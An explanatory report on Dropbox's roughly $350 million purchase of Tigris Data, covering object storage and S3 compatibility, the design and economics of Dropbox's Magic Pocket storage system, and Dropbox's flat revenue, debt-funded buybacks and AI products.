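# Dropbox's acquisition of Tigris Data

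## The two companies and the kind of storage they sell

In November 2026 Dropbox, the American file storage and sharing company, bought Tigris Data, a start-up that rents storage to developers of AI applications. The two signed the agreement on 3 November for about $350 million in cash, according to secwatch.observer's *Dropbox to buy Tigris Data for ~$350M cash, launches DBX Agent Cloud* (2026), an automated digest of Dropbox's filing with the US securities regulator. The deal became public on 5 November, and Dropbox had announced its completion by 26 November. Dropbox wanted Tigris for DBX Agent Cloud, its new storage service for companies and developers building AI applications (DBX is Dropbox's stock ticker). Kelly (2026), in *Dropbox targets AI infrastructure gains with $350m Tigris Data acquisition*, calls it the largest acquisition Dropbox has made. An earlier large purchase was HelloSign,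 a maker of electronic signature software, for $230 million (Corbett, 2019, *Dropbox Purchases Workflow Startup HelloSign for $230 Million*).

Dropbox was founded in 2007 and is based in San Francisco. Its original product is a folder that syncs across devices. When a user saves or edits a file in the folder, Dropbox's program copies it to the company's servers and from there to the user's other devices. A small amount of storage is free, and people and teams can subscribe for more. According to Morningstar's *Dropbox Inc*, the company pioneered this market and focuses on individuals and small to midsize businesses. In November 2025 Dropbox had more than 700 million registered users in about 180 countries, though registering does not require paying.

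Tigris sells storage to developers, whose programs store and fetch data by sending requests over the internet. Former Uber engineers founded the company, in 2022 according to Kelly. Ovais Tariq, its co-founder and chief executive, describes its customers in *Dropbox plans to acquire Tigris* (2026) as AI builders who generate images and video or work with the files that make up AI models, along with platforms on which other developers run their software. Someone who makes a picture with an AI image generator may be using Tigris without having heard of it.

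### Buckets, keys and objects

Tigris rents out object storage, which keeps each item whole under a name and lets programs reach it over a network. The best-known service of this kind is Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service), run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the field uses Amazon's vocabulary. AWS's *Working with objects in Amazon S3* defines a bucket as a container for objects, and an object as a file plus any metadata that describes it. Each object's name, called its key, is unique within its bucket.

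When a developer's program has made an image for a user and needs to store it, the program sends the storage service a "put" request containing the image, the name of a bucket, such as "user-images", and a key, such as "2026/11/cat.png". The service stores the image and confirms that it has done so. Any program with permission can then retrieve the image by sending a "get" request with the same bucket name and key. Both requests travel over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. In the scheme that the textbook publisher Packt describes, an object's address is a web address made up of the service's address, the bucket name and the object's name, in that order.

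Codefinity, a programming course provider, estimates that six requests cover 95% of what people do with S3. Besides put and get, a program can delete an object, copy it, or list the keys in a bucket, a thousand at a time. The sixth request, "head", fetches an object's metadata without its contents. A storage service's metadata records which objects exist, how large they are and where their bytes are stored. The service has to consult these records before it can answer a get, so much of the engineering in object storage goes into keeping them correct and quick to search.

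S3 stores names in a flat list and uses slashes to imitate folders, according to a guide from UNIL, the University of Lausanne. The key "2026/11/cat.png", for example, looks like a path through two folders, but neither exists. Warfield (2026), who works on S3 at Amazon, writes in *S3 Files and the changing face of S3* that a program listing a bucket can choose any character as the separator, and that some customers use several at once. He adds that a key can end in a slash, which makes a file look like a folder.

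### Changing one line in a large file

The folders on a laptop come from a filesystem, the part of an operating system that presents stored data as files that programs can open, edit in part and rename. A filesystem differs most clearly from object storage when someone makes a small correction to a big file, such as fixing one line near the middle of a 10-gigabyte log.

With a filesystem, a program opens the log, moves to the faulty line and overwrites perhaps a hundred bytes. If the new line is as long as the old one, nothing else in the file has to change, but a longer line would force the program to rewrite everything after it. Other programs that have the log open can see the correction almost immediately.

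An object store normally offers no way to change just a hundred bytes of an object. To correct one line of the log, the program has to download all 10 gigabytes, edit its copy, and upload the whole log again under the same key. That moves 20 gigabytes across the network, which takes about 80 seconds each way at one gigabit per second. According to AWS's documentation, S3 never adds partial objects, and a put can't update even a single piece of metadata without sending the entire object again. Some services now allow limited exceptions, such as adding data to the end of an object.

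Replacing an object carries a second risk when two programs are working on it. If both get the log, correct different lines, and put their copies back, the copy that arrives last replaces the other, and the other program's correction is lost without an error message. Zenko's *PUT Object*, the documentation of another object store, states that when several puts use the same name, only the last survives. Developers who expect such collisions have to guard against them in their own software or use conditional requests, which succeed only if the object is still in the state the program expects.

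Renaming is awkward too. According to Warfield, S3 has no rename request, so renaming a "folder" means copying every object whose key begins with the folder's name and then deleting the originals. A filesystem renames a folder in one step, and many programs rely on this to make a large change visible all at once.

Developers put up with all this because whole, unchanging objects make other things easier. No one can alter the second half of an object while a program is reading the first. The program can also confirm that the object arrived intact by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the contents. The arrival of a complete object can also signal that the next job should start, such as converting a newly uploaded video. S3 sends over 300 billion of these notifications a day to just one class of the programs that listen for them.

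The flat list of names helps object stores scale. Filesystems tend to keep all the records for one folder on a single machine, because many operations need several of them together. An object store can treat each key separately and handle many requests in parallel. Warfield mentions S3 "directories" that hold billions of objects and have hundreds of thousands of clients using them at once.

Still, a lot of software is written to work with files. Warfield's example is a genomics laboratory at the University of British Columbia, where S3 was cheap and suited to running many analyses in parallel, but every analysis tool needed a local filesystem. The researchers spent their time copying data between the two and managing duplicates that did not always match. AWS now has more than one product that lets programs use S3 data as files. Mountpoint, according to AWS, makes a bucket look like a folder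 in which programs can read existing files and create new ones, but not modify existing ones. S3 Files, which Amazon launched in April 2026, allows edits in a linked filesystem and sends the accumulated changes back to S3 as a single put about every 60 seconds. A programmer can then easily make the one-line correction to the log, but S3 still has to store a new 10-gigabyte object.

### What "S3-compatible" promises

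S3 is two decades old, and its request format has become the de facto standard for object storage. Its simplicity probably helped. AWS describes the service as intentionally minimal, and a rival that supported a handful of its requests could run most software written for S3. Rivals also imitated Amazon's documentation. Riak's manual for its Riak CS storage system describes the put request in almost the same sentences as Amazon's, and so does Zenko's.

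Newcomers also had a commercial reason to copy S3. A company with its own format would have had to persuade customers to rewrite working programs, and the makers of backup tools and data libraries to support another system. If it copied S3, that software would already work with its service. Each new copy gave programmers another reason to write for S3 first, since the same code would work with more than one supplier.

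A service is S3-compatible if it accepts the same requests as S3, so that software written for S3 works after a change of address and credentials (the keys that identify a customer). A developer moving from Amazon to Tigris may need to change only a few lines of configuration, but still has to copy the existing data, object by object.

The label "S3-compatible" does not guarantee a fixed set of features. Developers can safely assume that a service with this label supports put and get, but they can be less sure of features further from that core. Many S3 customers use versioning, which keeps the old copy of an object when a new one replaces it. The Riak CS manual suggests that developers who need versioning build it into their own applications. Since 2024 Amazon has also added S3 Tables for structured data, S3 Vectors for searching by similarity of meaning, and S3 Files. An S3-compatible service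 may not offer versioning or any of these newer features.

Amazon can change the format whenever it chooses, and the companies that copy it have to decide whether to follow. For example, S3 used to let customers grant access to an object by naming a person's email address. It stopped accepting such requests on 1 October 2025 and now returns an error, according to AWS's *PutObject*. Amazon also set the end of that month as the end of life for its older SOAP interface, according to AWS's *PutObject (SOAP API)*. A smaller service that matched S3 in September 2025 could therefore have differed from it in November without changing anything itself. Few customers are likely to have noticed these changes, since both features were already being phased out.

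A customer also cannot tell from S3 compatibility how fast a service responds, how often it fails, how safely it keeps data or what it charges. Two S3-compatible services can accept the same get request and take very different amounts of time to fulfil it, depending on how far the data has to travel.

Cloud providers often charge an egress fee, usually per gigabyte, for data that leaves their network. This fee matters especially to customers who want to combine suppliers. For example, a developer might store training images with one provider and rent GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, from another. The first provider can then charge the fee every time the GPUs read the images, not just once when the developer switches providers. The developer can avoid the fee by renting GPUs from the company that already stores the data, which gives customers of a large cloud provider a reason to stay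 there even when other providers accept the same request format. Tigris charges no egress fees, and Tariq told customers that this would not change under Dropbox.

### Model weights and agents

AI developers keep many kinds of data in object storage, and model weights suit it especially well. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a computer has to load them before the model can run. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Developers write these files once, rarely need to edit part of them, and read them in full each time they start another machine to run the model. If the machine and the storage belong to different providers, each start can incur an egress fee on the full 140 gigabytes.

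AI agents are a harder case. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, including tools that read and write files. Dropbox has begun to offer its ordinary users something similar. Dropbox's *From storage to action* describes a feature that takes a goal from the user, finds the relevant files, proposes a plan, and, once the user approves, acts on the files directly. This kind of work involves searching through folders, changing individual paragraphs, and renaming files, which is much closer to correcting one line of the log than to loading a model.

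Warfield has noticed the same thing about agents that write software. They readily use the standard command-line tools that operate on local files. When the data is in S3, an agent has to reason through extra steps, listing the objects and copying the ones it wants to a local disk, before it can begin. This mismatch helps explain why Dropbox and Tigris, having started with object storage, named a filesystem interface among the first things they planned to add.

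## How Dropbox came to run its own storage, 2007 to 2026

For its first eight years, Dropbox bought large amounts of the kind of storage it now wants to sell. It kept its metadata and web servers in data centers it managed, and stored the contents of users' files on Amazon S3. In a March 2016 post quoted by Fortune (2016), the company called itself an early adopter of S3 and credited the service with letting it grow quickly and reliably.

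Dropbox's stored data grew from 40 petabytes (40 million gigabytes) in 2012 to over 600 petabytes by 2016, according to *Seventh-generation server hardware at Dropbox* (Shobe and Mednick, 2025). Dropbox engineers started writing their own storage system, Magic Pocket, in the summer of 2013 and had a first version of the code after about six months, according to a Wired article quoted in MacStories' *Dropbox’s Exodus From the Amazon Cloud Empire*. SiliconANGLE's *Dropbox bails out of Amazon’s cloud* (2016) reported that the system was running by early 2015 and held 90% of users' data by that October. Akhil Gupta, then Dropbox's vice president of engineering, said the company had to build everything from scratch because no open-source system had proved reliable at that scale.

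Accounts differ on how much data Dropbox moved. Shobe and Mednick write that it was over 90% of roughly 600 petabytes, or more than about 540. Business Insider's *Dropbox had a 'no mistakes' policy with a ticking clock* (2016) gives 500 petabytes. The conference series @Scale gives 2 exabytes, about four times as much. The larger figure may be for disk space rather than users' data, since Dropbox keeps each piece of a file in more than one place.

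Dropbox never moved all of its storage off Amazon Web Services (AWS). CIO Dive reported in 2016 that Dropbox kept using AWS to store data in Germany for European business customers who requested it. In 2018, GeekWire reported that Dropbox still used AWS for less than 10% of its storage and had three data centers in the United States and none in Europe.

### What the move saved

The best evidence on savings is Dropbox's prospectus for its 2018 initial public offering. In 2016 the company paid its outside storage provider $92.5 million less than in 2015. Its own equipment, buildings and support cost $53.0 million more, which left a net saving of $39.5 million. In 2017 infrastructure costs fell by another $35.1 million.

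Each of the two numbers is a change from the year before, so infrastructure cost $74.6 million less in 2017 than in 2015. The total saving over the two years, measured against 2015, was about $114 million. GeekWire added the two numbers and reported $74.6 million as the two-year saving, but that was the saving for 2017 alone.

Even that total is only a rough guide to what Dropbox gained by leaving S3. The comparison year, 2015, was expensive because Dropbox was storing much of its data twice during the move, a practice it did not end entirely until the last quarter of 2016. The prospectus also includes savings from other measures, such as closing free accounts whose owners had been inactive for a year and had not answered several emails. On the other hand, Dropbox's Amazon bill would probably have risen had it stayed, because the number of paying users grew from 6.5 million to 11.0 million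 between 2015 and 2017. The prospectus does not estimate that increase.

Dropbox's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service, rose from 33% in 2015 to 67% in 2017. Magic Pocket was only part of the reason, because revenue also grew from $604 million to $1,107 million. If the cost of delivering the service had stayed at its 2015 level, the margin would still have reached 63%. Magic Pocket probably contributed more by letting Dropbox add so many customers without its costs rising than by reducing those costs.

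Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for equipment and buildings, went from minus $63.9 million to $305.0 million over the same two years. The prospectus warns that this measure leaves out equipment acquired under capital leases, long leases that resemble buying on credit. Dropbox leased some of its storage hardware this way, so the figure somewhat overstates the improvement.

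### From a file to blocks on disk

Dropbox's software cuts each file into blocks of up to 4 megabytes, compresses and encrypts them, and sends them to Magic Pocket for storage. According to *Inside the Magic Pocket* (Cowling, 2016), each block is usually named by its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number that a standard formula computes from the block's contents. Identical blocks always get the same hash, and different blocks in practice never do, so Magic Pocket can check whether it already has a block before storing it.

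Magic Pocket never changes a block after writing it. A separate system, FileJournal, tracks users' edits. The 10-gigabyte log from the previous section makes about 2,500 blocks. If a user corrects one line without changing its length, usually only one block differs. Dropbox can store the new block under its new hash, record that the file now includes it, and leave the other blocks alone. An ordinary S3 customer would have to upload the whole log again.

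Four megabytes is an awkwardly small unit to manage in a system this large, so Magic Pocket groups blocks that arrive at about the same time into one-gigabyte containers. Dropbox calls these buckets, but they are unrelated to the buckets that S3 customers create. One or more buckets form a volume, which Magic Pocket places on a set of machines. Each volume belongs to a cell, a self-contained cluster that had around 50 petabytes of raw disk space when Cowling wrote. The cells are in zones in the western, central and eastern United States.

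When a block arrives, a front-end server looks up its hash in the Block Index, a very large database that gives the cell and bucket of every block. If the block is new, the server picks a volume that is open for writing, uses a second, smaller table to find the machines that hold that volume, and sends the block to all of them. The server adds the block to the index and reports success only after every machine has confirmed that the block is safely on disk. If any machine fails to confirm, the server tries again with another volume. A background process copies the block to another zone, normally within a second.

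To read the block back, a front-end server goes through the same two tables and fetches it from one of the machines.

Fewer than half a dozen people built most of Magic Pocket, so Cowling's team had good reason to keep it simple, and they chose simpler methods at several points. They had planned a custom database for the Block Index but settled on MySQL, a widely used database that Dropbox already ran on thousands of machines. They also made each write wait for every machine in a volume. Accepting a write once most machines had confirmed it might have avoided some delays, but it would have made the system harder to reason about.

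### Copies, spare pieces and failed disks

A file is most likely to be read in its first hour, while Dropbox is syncing it to the owner's other devices and to colleagues. After that, people open it less and less. Dropbox therefore designed Magic Pocket to hold several full copies of a new block at first and to switch later to erasure coding, which takes less space.

In a simple form of erasure coding, one disk stores the number 5, another stores 7, and a single spare stores their sum, 12. If the first disk fails, subtracting 7 from 12 recovers the 5. Reed-Solomon codes, a standard family of erasure codes, extend this idea to several spares.

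Keeping three full copies of data takes 3 bytes of disk for every byte stored, and the data survives the loss of any two copies. A system can instead split the data into six equal pieces, compute three spare pieces of the same size, and put the nine on different machines. This takes 1.5 bytes of disk per byte stored, and the data survives the loss of any three pieces because any six are enough to rebuild it. For 600 petabytes of files, this method would take 900 petabytes of disk in one region, while three copies would take 1,800.

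The drawback is that repairs create more traffic. To replace a lost gigabyte, a system with full copies reads one gigabyte from another copy, while a system with six data pieces and three spares has to read six gigabytes, one from each of six machines. Rebuilding a full 32-terabyte disk therefore means reading 192 terabytes instead of 32, most of it over the network.

In 2016 Dropbox described its code as a Reed-Solomon variant similar to Local Reconstruction Codes, in which some spares cover only part of the data. In the example, the six data pieces could form two groups of three, each with its own spare, along with two spares computed from all six. Rebuilding one lost data piece would then require reading three pieces instead of six, but the total of ten pieces would raise disk use to about 1.67 bytes per byte of data. This can be worthwhile because single failures are much more common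 than several at once. Dropbox also arranges the pieces so that each block is stored whole on one machine and an ordinary read needs only one disk.

A coordinating program in each cell, called the Master, handles failures. If a storage device has been unreachable for 15 minutes, the Master treats it as failed. The wait lets a machine restart without triggering a needless repair. The Master then closes every volume that had data on the device, so that no new blocks can arrive during the repair, and selects the devices that will supply the missing data and those that will receive it.

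Magic Pocket scatters volumes almost at random within a cell, which speeds up repairs. Each device holds parts of several thousand volumes, and the other parts of those volumes are spread across hundreds of devices. These devices can all work on the repair at once, so no single disk or network link has to handle much of it.

When the new pieces are in place, the Master gives each repaired volume a higher generation number and records its new location. If the failed device comes back, its old number marks its data as out of date. In one odd case Cowling describes, a database server froze for an hour and then passed on an old request, after the Master had restarted and ordered a different set of repairs.

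### Denser disks and fewer racks

Magic Pocket never edits a block in place, so it was well suited to shingled magnetic recording disks, which many programs can't easily use. These disks overlap tracks of data like roof shingles to fit more on each platter. Rewriting one track would damage its neighbor, so software has to fill each zone of the disk in order. Dropbox's *Extending Magic Pocket Innovation with the first petabyte scale SMR drive deployment* explains that Magic Pocket already wrote its one-gigabyte containers from beginning to end. Dropbox began using these disks in 2018. They made up about a quarter of its hard disks in 2019 and 90% by 2023, according to Dropbox, and Shobe and Mednick put the share at over 99% in 2025.

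Ummadi and Shobe (2024), in *Scaling Magic Pocket An Exabyte Scale Object Storage System*, estimate that shingling adds 10% to 20% to a disk's capacity. The rest of the gain in density came from better disks and from putting more of them in each rack. Their figures for four generations of Dropbox's storage hardware show how much less space an exabyte now needs:

| Hardware generation | Racks per exabyte | Power per rack (kW) | Power per exabyte (kW) |
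|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1,456 | 6.46 | 9,408 |
| Fifth | 642 | 7.6 | 4,883 |
| Sixth | 411 | 8.2 | 3,371 |
| Seventh | 360 | 10 | 4,000 |

The last row is odd because it has the seventh generation using more power per exabyte than the sixth, and because 360 racks at 10 kilowatts come to 3,600 kilowatts, not 4,000. When Shobe and Mednick announced the seventh generation the following year, they wrote that power use per petabyte had gone down. The 2024 figure may have been a cautious estimate for planning.

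Dropbox now needs less than half as much power to support a petabyte of storage as it did in 2020, according to *Improving infrastructure efficiency for growing demand in the age of AI* (Yakovlev, 2026). Denser disks account for part of the reduction. The company also spins down idle disks and switches off idle servers, which can return to service within minutes.

Dropbox's recent descriptions of its total capacity are less exact. Shobe and Mednick mention tens of thousands of servers and millions of drives. In slides on a CERN website, Dropbox counts more than 650,000 disks in over 12,000 storage machines, so the "millions" may include drives outside Magic Pocket. Agriel (2026), in *Improving storage efficiency in Magic Pocket, our immutable blob store*, says the system holds trillions of blobs, a more general word for what Cowling called blocks. Ummadi and Shobe give an average request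 size of about one megabyte. If stored blobs are also about that size, a trillion of them hold about an exabyte of data, not counting any spare pieces.

Bigger disks make a server take longer to empty for repair. The seventh-generation server was designed to hold more than 6 petabytes, and Dropbox had to redesign its network to move that much data off a machine, according to AnandTech's *Dropbox Shares Preparations for HAMR Hard Drives, Focusing On Reducing Drive Vibrations*. Even at 200 gigabits per second, Dropbox's target speed for storage servers, moving 6 petabytes takes almost three days.

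Larger disks also handle fewer reads per terabyte. Dropbox's disks have grown from about 14 terabytes to as much as 32, but most hard disks still have a single arm that moves all the read heads together. A 32-terabyte disk can handle about as many scattered reads per second as a 14-terabyte one, so each terabyte gets less than half as many. Ummadi and Shobe list this among their main challenges and see only limited ways for software to help. The limit matters little for old tax records but could matter a good deal for data that AI developers read repeatedly.

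### How much of this experience carries over to developers

Tariq wrote in the acquisition announcement that Dropbox brings "nearly two decades" of experience operating storage at massive scale. The announcement also quotes Ashraf Alkarmi, Dropbox's co-chief executive, on extending the company's storage expertise to businesses that build AI applications.

Dropbox has managed its own metadata since 2007, according to Built In's *How Dropbox Optimized Its Storage System After Ditching AWS*, but Amazon held most of the files until 2015. Dropbox has therefore stored most of its users' files on its own machines for about eleven years, so "nearly two decades" overstates it. Eleven years is still a long time, and few companies have run a storage system as large.

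Much of what Dropbox learned would apply to any storage business. It buys disks in bulk, and its engineers work with manufacturers on new models before most customers can get them. Its methods for spreading data across machines and repairing it after a failure work for any kind of data. Ummadi and Shobe say that 8 to 10 engineers run Magic Pocket, with help from other teams such as those that manage hardware and data centers, so labor costs are low. With FileJournal, Dropbox has also already built editable files on top of blocks that never change, which is useful experience for a company that plans to offer a filesystem interface.

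But Dropbox "tailored" Magic Pocket "specifically for the demands of" file syncing and sharing, its engineers wrote in a conference abstract, SNIA's *Scaling Magic Pocket*. Ummadi and Shobe list only three requests: put, get and delete. A developer using an S3-compatible service also expects to list a bucket's contents, name an object, and later replace it under the same name. Magic Pocket's names are mostly hashes, which change whenever the contents do. A 140-gigabyte file of model weights would have to be split into 35,000 blocks, and another system would have to keep track of them. To sell Magic Pocket as object storage, Dropbox would need a substantial layer of software above it. Tigris already has software that presents S3-style storage to developers.

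Dropbox has some practice with such layers. Several of its teams use Magic Pocket through interfaces that the storage team maintains, according to Agriel's talk *Magic Pocket*. Ranjan (2025), who manages engineers on that team, has described putting one interface in front of several storage systems and grouping requests to save money. But these users all work for Dropbox, so if one team's program floods the system with requests, the storage engineers can ask that team to change it. A public service has to limit each customer automatically so that one customer's burst of activity doesn't slow down the rest.

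The loads would also differ. Dropbox's hundreds of millions of users are very predictable as a group, because no one person's habits make much difference to the total. At the time of the 2018 prospectus, no customer accounted for more than 1% of revenue. A storage service for AI companies may depend on far fewer and larger customers, any of which could, at short notice, start a training run that reads petabytes of data. Magic Pocket's large hard disks suit files that people rarely open after the first day. Developers may read the same training data many times, and to serve those reads from its hard disks, Dropbox would probably need to add faster storage in front of them.

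An incident that Agriel describes shows how much Magic Pocket relied on consistent usage, even with Dropbox as its only customer. Because blobs never change, deleting one doesn't immediately free any disk space. To reclaim the space, a process called compaction copies the live blobs from partly empty volumes into new ones. In 2025 Dropbox introduced a service that wrote data directly in erasure-coded form, without first storing full copies. Some of its volumes were less than 5% full but took up as much disk space as full ones, more than twenty times what their data needed. No one noticed the problem for weeks.

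The existing compaction method could not catch up because it was designed for a system in which most volumes were nearly full. Dropbox's engineers added one method that combines several half-empty volumes at a time and another that drains the emptiest ones. Within a week, cells using the first new method had 30% to 50% less storage overhead than cells using only the old one. Wasted space eventually fell below its pre-incident level, and the team set up monitoring to catch similar problems earlier.

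The team found an unusual fault and left the system better than before, which could be a good sign for a developer service. But the fault came from a change that Dropbox itself had made, and outside customers would bring changes that Dropbox neither planned nor knew about. A higher rate of deletion is a likely example. Agriel reports millions of deletes a day among trillions of blobs, or about one blob in a million. Developers whose AI agents create temporary files and delete them within the hour could delete a far larger share of their data, and compaction might then become one of the main costs of running the service.

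Downtime can also do more harm to a developer than to someone who syncs files. In 2016 Dropbox reported that Magic Pocket was available more than 99.99% of the time, which allows for up to 53 minutes of downtime a year. When Dropbox is unreachable, a person with a synced folder can usually keep working on the copy on their laptop. An application that can't reach its storage may stop working for all of its users at once, and its owner may expect compensation under a contract. Billing by usage would also be new to Magic Pocket. Dropbox's subscribers pay a fixed price for a plan, whereas object storage providers usually charge by the gigabyte and often by the request, so they have to measure each customer's use accurately enough to bill for it.

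Tigris's staff have dealt with outside developers from the start. Tariq accordingly describes Dropbox as contributing its experience of operating storage at scale, and Tigris as contributing the product that developers use. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that Dropbox already knows how to run a storage service for outside developers.

Capacity planning may be the hardest part to share. Yakovlev writes that Dropbox makes many capacity decisions months or even years before it needs the equipment. Suppose an AI company arrives with 40 petabytes, as much as all of Dropbox stored in 2012. At 1.5 bytes of disk per byte of data, it would need 60 petabytes of disk in each region that holds its data, or about 22 seventh-generation racks. Dropbox could probably fit one such customer into its spare capacity, but several in the same quarter would be harder. Its long experience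 of forecasting how people use synced folders would help little in predicting when such customers might arrive.

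## Dropbox's flat revenue and its turn to AI products, 2018 to October 2026

Running its own storage let Dropbox add subscribers cheaply, but by 2024 it had almost stopped adding them. The company went public in March 2018, after revenue of $1.1 billion in 2017. *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations* (2026), a summary for investors by StockStory, reports that revenue grew an average of 4.5% a year over the five years to mid-2026 but was flat over the last two. Those rates imply revenue of about $2.0 billion in the year to June 2021. Revenue therefore grew roughly 19% a year from 2017 to mid-2021 and 8% a year for the next three years, then levelled off at about $2.5 billion.

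The number of paying users followed a similar pattern, rising from 11.0 million at the end of 2017 to 18.22 million at the end of 2024, then falling to 18.08 million a year later. Dropbox's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, attributes the decline mainly to weak demand from business teams, a smaller sales effort after job cuts, and the shrinking of FormSwift, an online forms service Dropbox had bought. New subscribers were also choosing cheaper plans, and average yearly revenue per paying user fell from $140.23 to $138.91.

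Operating income rose 42%, from $486 million in 2024 to $689 million in 2025, although revenue fell 1.1%. Most of the increase came from spending less on staff and advertising. In October 2024 Drew Houston, Dropbox's co-founder and chief executive, told employees that the company would cut 528 jobs, about 20% of the total (Dropbox's *An update from Drew* (2024)). In 2025, spending fell by $183 million on research and development and by $91 million on sales and marketing. Dropbox ended the year with 2,113 full-time employees and made a smaller round of cuts in the second quarter of 2026, when it merged its product teams.

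A company can't raise profit this way indefinitely, and Dropbox's infrastructure costs were already rising. It spent $53 million more on them in 2025, partly to replace aging data center equipment, and its gross margin fell from 83% to 80%.

Dropbox's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 6 August reports revenue of $631.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, up from $625.7 million a year earlier. Free cash flow was $235.2 million, or 37.2% of revenue, down from 41.3%. As in 2017, the measure leaves out leased equipment. Subtracting the quarter's $35.3 million in lease repayments would lower the margin to about 32%. But few businesses turn even 32% of their revenue into spare cash. Dropbox's difficulty was finding investments that would make the company grow.

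### How Dropbox reports growth

In the August results, Ashraf Alkarmi, by then co-chief executive, described the core business's recovery as more than "a one-quarter event." The core business excludes FormSwift, a service that helps people fill in business forms and agreements. Dropbox sharply reduced its investment in FormSwift at the beginning of 2025 and plans to close it by the end of 2026, so it reports revenue growth both with and without the service. It also reports growth at constant exchange rates.

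| Revenue growth on a year earlier | Full year 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | -1.1% | +0.9% |
| Without FormSwift | +0.2% | +1.7% |
| Without FormSwift, at constant exchange rates | 0% | +0.1% |

Dropbox does not state FormSwift's revenue here, but judging from the first two rows, it must have been a little over $30 million lower in 2025 than in 2024, and about $5 million lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

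Excluding FormSwift is reasonable for forecasting Dropbox's performance in 2027, when FormSwift should no longer exist, but less so for judging the company's management, which chose to buy FormSwift and then gave up on it.

Exchange rates affected revenue growth more than FormSwift did in the second quarter. Some subscribers pay in euros, pounds, yen and other currencies, and these payments were worth more in dollars than a year earlier. At constant exchange rates, growth excluding FormSwift was 0.1% rather than 1.7%. Including FormSwift, revenue at constant exchange rates must have fallen by about 0.7%.

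The number of paying users, which is better evidence of a recovery, rose by 96,000 in the quarter to 18.19 million, the third quarterly increase in a row. Dropbox credits much of the latest rise to Simple, one of its plans for individuals. So the core business had probably stopped shrinking after the losses of 2025, but it was hardly growing. In August, Dropbox (2026) told investors it expected full-year revenue of $2.513 billion to $2.523 billion. The midpoint is slightly below the 2025 figure, even with an expected $31 million gain from exchange rates.

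### Borrowing to buy back shares

Dropbox used most of its spare cash, and a good deal of borrowed money, to buy its own shares.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 2,548 | 2,521 | 1,261 |
| Free cash flow ($ million) | 872 | 931 | 439 |
| Spent on buybacks ($ million) | 1,242 | 1,714 | 697 |
| Paying users at end of period (million) | 18.22 | 18.08 | 18.19 |

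Over these two and a half years the company spent about $3.65 billion on buybacks and generated $2.24 billion of free cash flow. It covered much of the gap with a loan secured on its assets. Dropbox arranged to borrow up to $2 billion in December 2024 and added $700 million in September 2025 to repay notes due in March 2026. By the end of June 2026 it owed about $2.6 billion on the loan and $0.7 billion on notes due in 2028, and held $1.1 billion in cash and short-term investments.

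The notes Dropbox repaid in 2026 had carried no regular interest. Interest on the loan is 3.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Net interest expense rose from $18.6 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $50.0 million a year later, more than the about $35 million the company spent repaying its equipment leases.

Buybacks can make a flat company appear to be growing, because they divide the same profit among fewer shares. Dropbox's net income fell 24% in the second quarter of 2026, but the average number of shares had fallen 18%, so earnings per share fell only 7%, from 45 cents to 42.

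Dropbox prefers to emphasize "unlevered" free cash flow per share, which adds back the after-tax interest on its debt. This measure rose by 25%, mostly because there were fewer shares. Total unlevered free cash flow rose by less than 3%. The per-share measure includes the benefit of buying back shares with borrowed money but excludes the interest on that debt. Ordinary free cash flow fell by 9% in total but rose by about 11% per share, which is still a gain for shareholders who kept their shares, though less than half the one Dropbox highlights.

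In June 2026 Dropbox arranged a further $400 million line of credit, which it had not used by the end of that month, and its board approved another $900 million of buybacks (Dropbox's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 1 June). The credit agreement limits the company's total borrowing relative to its earnings, but Dropbox could still afford an acquisition. In the second quarter alone it spent $330 million on its own shares, almost as much as it would later pay for Tigris.

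### Earlier acquisitions

Before Tigris, Dropbox mostly bought companies whose products it could sell to people who already stored documents with it. The largest was HelloSign, whose software Dropbox now sells as Dropbox Sign. Dropbox bought it in 2019 for $230 million. In 2021 it bought DocSend, which lets the sender of a document see who has opened it and how long they spent on each page. It bought FormSwift in 2022.

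These purchases had mixed results. In 2025 DocSend grew strongly and Sign did slightly better than Dropbox had expected, according to the company's annual report, while FormSwift was the main drag on revenue.

Dropbox's next purchases, four companies bought in 2024 and 2025, were smaller and had more to do with AI. Reclaim.ai makes a tool that helps people set priorities and plan their calendars. Nira worked on controlling who can open a company's documents, Promoted.ai on ranking search results, and Mobius Labs on AI models that interpret images, audio and video. Dropbox paid $57.8 million in cash for acquisitions in 2024 and $13.1 million in 2025, so the four together can't have cost more than about $71 million in cash up front, and Tigris cost almost five times that.

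Tigris also differs from all of these companies in what it sells. A freelance designer who subscribes to Dropbox might well want to sign a contract, track a proposal or plan a week, but has no use for a service that stores model weights. Dropbox could advertise HelloSign inside its existing product, but it has to find most of Tigris's future customers elsewhere.

### Dash, from new business to feature

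Dropbox introduced Dash, its first large AI product, in 2023. In an interview with Fortune (2023) that June, Houston described AI as a "silicon brain" that could now read text. He saw an opening for Dropbox because people already kept much of their important information there.

Dash is a search tool that lets a team search Dropbox and other connected services from one place. Someone looking for the current version of a budget doesn't need to remember whether a colleague saved it in Dropbox or posted it in a chat. Dash uses AI to pick out relevant results and shows each person only material they already have permission to open. Dropbox sells it to teams for an additional fee.

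By October 2024 Dash had become central to Dropbox's plans. Houston wrote in his email about the job cuts that the file syncing and sharing business had "matured" and that the company was building its next phase of growth with products like Dash. Dropbox would rely on the older business for cash.

Less than two years later, Dropbox had largely reversed this plan. Alkarmi told investors in August 2026 that the company now saw a bigger opportunity in building Dash's features into Dropbox itself than in selling a separate product to some of its customers. He said people responded best to AI that worked with their own files and helped them finish a task. Dropbox was testing the combined product with a small group and planned to offer it much more widely by the end of the year.

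Ross Tennenbaum, the chief financial officer, said Dropbox had gone wrong by moving its attention away from file syncing for several years because it "no longer believed it represented our greatest opportunity." Dropbox returned to growth by going back to basics such as prices, checkout pages and helping new customers get started.

Neither executive gave a revenue figure for Dash in those remarks, and they probably would have mentioned a large one. Dash may still be valuable as a feature if it leads subscribers to stay or choose a more expensive plan, but that value will be hard to separate from the effect of everything else Dropbox does to keep them. The costs are easier to see in Dropbox's gross margin (excluding items such as stock-based pay), which fell by about 0.6 percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of the computing needed to give more teams AI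 features.

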